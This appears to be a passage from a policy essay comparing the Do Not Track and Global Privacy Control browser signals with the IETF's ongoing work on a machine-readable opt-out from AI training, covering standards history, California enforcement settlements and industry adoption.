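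The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, left the talks in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that Peter Swire, a co-chair who had left shortly before, doubted that the rest of the group could succeed. The W3C polled the remaining members on whether to continue. Microsoft and two of the three co-chairs were in favour, according to Consumer Watchdog. The work continued for another five years.

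Both documents reached the stage at which the W3C asks companies to try a specification in practice. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page records that the group was closed on 17 January 2019. The W3C republished the texts as notes, which are not standards. The official reason, given in W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, was that there had not been enough deployment to justify going further.

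Even the wording of that explanation caused disagreement. A proposed version blamed W3C members for being unwilling to implement the standard, but Seltzer, a W3C lawyer, thought the problem was the websites. Seltzer had a point. The major browsers could all send the signal, but it was useless unless the companies receiving it responded.

### Who honoured it, and what happened to the threat

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of the companies that honoured Do Not Track, but few well-known ones did. Twitter, Pinterest and Medium publicly honoured it. Yahoo stopped in 2014 and Twitter in 2017. Google and Facebook, the largest sellers of targeted advertising, generally did not change their practices when they received the signal, even though Google's browser could send it.

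Legislation was a credible threat at first. Members of both houses of Congress introduced Do Not Track bills in 2011, and in February 2012 the advertising alliance promised at a White House event to honour the signal. But Congress passed neither bill and never gave the FTC the power to enforce the signal. The alliance left the group once a law looked less likely. The theory of the shadow of hierarchy would predict this, although Microsoft's default had also given the alliance a new reason to leave.

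Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part in the talks, later argued that the signal could have succeeded only if failing to agree had been worse for the advertising industry, as quoted by Secure Privacy. Advertisers could keep tracking people while the talks lasted, so they had little reason to finish them.

A law California passed in 2013 required websites to disclose how they responded to the Do Not Track signal, but not to honour it. A site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it did not respond to the signal, and many did. A law that merely refers to a voluntary text may therefore change what companies write but little else.

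### Global Privacy Control

Researchers and privacy-focused companies developed Global Privacy Control in 2020. One developer listed in Wikipedia's *Global Privacy Control* is Ashkan Soltani, a former FTC chief technologist who later ran California's privacy agency. The signal works much like Do Not Track, with a browser or extension adding a short line to each request. But its meaning is narrower, as the user is asking a business only not to sell their personal information or share it with third parties.

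Californians already had a legal right to make that request. State regulations issued in 2020 required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request, so users no longer had to find and fill in a form on every site.

The first public penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company had sold customers' data without telling them and had ignored Global Privacy Control. Sephora had let other companies collect data about its visitors in exchange for analytics and advertising services, which the state treated as a sale. Bonta's office had given Sephora 30 days to fix the problem before taking action.

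California has brought more cases since then. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after Bonta's investigators found that it kept sharing data about people who had opted out. That September the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. California, Colorado and Connecticut also announced a joint investigation of businesses that did not honour the signal. These amounts are small for large companies. The cases show that some businesses were still ignoring the signal after Sephora paid, but not what share of businesses comply.

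By 2026, twelve US states required businesses to recognize Global Privacy Control or a similar signal, according to Khoshbakht's *Global Privacy Control and Hybrid Consent Modes*. Californian businesses must also show users that they have honoured the signal.

All this happened without a finished specification. The W3C published its first official draft in November 2024, more than two years after the Sephora settlement. The W3C's *First Public Working Draft* (2024) describes the signal as meant to work with laws that make such requests enforceable. The W3C (2026) issued another working draft on 23 April, and the signal does not appear to have become a standard by early December 2026.

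California avoided citing an unsettled text by describing in its regulations what a valid signal has to do. The W3C can therefore revise the draft specification without changing anyone's legal duty. This would be harder with a safety code, because a sound test for dangerous capabilities is too complex to state in one sentence like "do not sell my data."

Browser makers will also have a legal duty from January 2027, when a Californian law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal. Google's Chrome has been the most important browser without one. In January 2026, *Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki, 2026) proposed building the signal into Chromium, the open-source software Chrome is based on. The coming law is a likely reason for the proposal, though the proposal alone doesn't establish this.

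### What the comparison can isolate

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control make an unusually good comparison because both are a single yes-or-no request from a browser, and both went to the W3C without becoming a standard. They also share some of the same people. Justin Brookman, who co-chaired the Do Not Track group, is an editor of the *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide*, along with Zucker-Scharff and Zimmeck. The obvious difference is that a company can be penalized for ignoring Global Privacy Control, but the law may not be the only reason the two signals fared differently.

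But several other things differed too:

- Global Privacy Control asks for less. A company can keep collecting data on its own site for its own use.
- Companies covered by California's law already needed a system for handling opt-outs, so responding to a browser signal was a smaller extra cost.
- For its first years, the signal came mostly from people who had chosen a privacy-focused browser or changed a setting. Advertisers had feared a flood of automatic requests in 2012.
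- Its designers had watched the earlier effort fail and could avoid some of its mistakes.

Some of these differences are effects of the law. Legislators had already defined a sale of personal information, so the designers did not have to negotiate a definition with the advertising industry. The Do Not Track group had spent years on that question. The law also penalized companies for ignoring the signal.

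Researchers could better distinguish between these explanations by visiting the same sites with the signal switched on, once from California and once from a state without such a law. If a company stops sharing data only for the Californian visitor, the signal's low cost and clear wording can't be the main reason, because they are the same in both places. If the company treats both visitors alike, the result is harder to interpret, since it may be running one system everywhere to save money.

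Robots.txt shows that a signal can work without legal pressure, since search engines followed it for decades because doing so suited them. The law seems to matter most when following a signal means giving up something valuable, as is true of both privacy signals and increasingly of robots.txt for AI developers.

### A signal for AI training

The IETF is now working on a signal that combines features of all three. Robots.txt can tell a crawler to stay away, but a site owner may want to appear in search results and still object to AI training. A Google engineer explained in a video covered by *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) that the standard applies to crawling, not to how companies use the content. The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group is supposed to fill that gap.

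The IETF approved the AIPREF group on 7 January 2025 and gave it until 31 August to deliver two specifications, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. One is a vocabulary for the uses a site can allow or refuse, and the other describes how to attach those preferences to web pages. Like the Do Not Track group, which divided its work in much the same way, AIPREF has had more trouble with what the preferences mean than with their format.

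Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported that the group seemed close to agreement in July 2025, with two issues left to settle on the vocabulary. Open Future may have been optimistic, because the vocabulary was based on its own proposal. When the chairs asked for final comments in September, several participants objected to the whole approach, arguing that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI to rank results, for example, so a site that refused all "AI use" might disappear from ordinary search.

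The editors responded with categories based on how a company uses the content. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes categories for producing foundation models, generating output for users, and providing search results that show only links and exact excerpts. The group moved its deadline to August 2026.

The group missed that deadline too. At a meeting in March 2026, co-chair Mark Nottingham said that the group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary but made little progress between meetings, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). IETF records show that the draft on attaching preferences had expired by July. In August, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) warned in capital letters that its text did not reflect consensus. The group published another version in September, and in November Nottingham polled members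 about meeting again in February 2027. Neither specification appears to be finished as of early December 2026.

*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has largely agreed on a definition of AI training and provisionally on one of search. It is still arguing about what happens after training, when a chatbot reads a page to answer somebody's question, which one participant in the March discussions called "the central issue". In TollBit's figures, this kind of fetching grew while crawling for training fell, so a standard limited to training would leave out much of what publishers now object to.

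### Companies adopt a draft before the IETF does

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support a shared way for sites to refuse AI training. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a separate draft by Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, describes the method but has no formal standing at the IETF. A site adds a group of rules to robots.txt and names AI training as a purpose where it would normally name a crawler. It can refuse training for the whole site and make an exception for, say, its press kit. Because the grammar doesn't change, many existing crawlers should be able to read the new rules with little work.

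None of the companies had started honouring the signal when they announced it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft plans to begin on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic had begun building it but gave no date. Google will also use the signal to keep a site's pages out of some Gemini answers.

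Cloudflare already adds lines about search, AI input and AI training to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, and an IETF draft for these "content signals" takes terms from AIPREF's vocabulary. This is one of the clearer cases of companies using an unfinished text, because the borrowing is explicit. It may also revive the argument over Microsoft's default in 2012. If Cloudflare writes a preference into a customer's file automatically, an AI developer could say that the site owner never expressed one.

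Early adoption has other risks. Cooper points out that AIPREF may adopt Kelley's draft, merge it into its own or do neither, so site owners could have to maintain two sets of rules. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will also stop treating its older tags as an AI opt-out. Sites that rely on those tags will lose their opt-out unless they act, even though the replacement is still only one engineer's proposal.

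### Which precedent fits?

In the United States, the training signal looks much like Do Not Track. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary. On the same day, the company published a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone", so it evidently still held that it may train on public material without permission. If American courts agree, a company could withdraw its support for the signal with little legal risk.

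In Europe the signal is closer to Global Privacy Control, because machine-readable opt-outs already have legal effect there. Signatories of the EU code's copyright chapter also promise to respect them. Cooper writes that AIPREF was started partly because that code was being drafted. Google has cited requests from regulators and consistency with the code as reasons to support the new signal, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論*. Britain, where the talks on training data collapsed, has neither legal backing for opt-outs nor a code that commits companies to respect them.

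The four companies have not said that they will limit the signal to European sites, which is mildly encouraging for publishers elsewhere, but compliance will be difficult to check. Publishers can use the new signal to let a crawler fetch a page for search while asking the company not to train on it. A site's server logs can show that the crawler fetched the page, but TollBit's method can't detect whether the company kept its promise not to train on it. A publisher would need access to the company's training records, which a European regulator might be able to demand but a website owner in Ohio probably could not.
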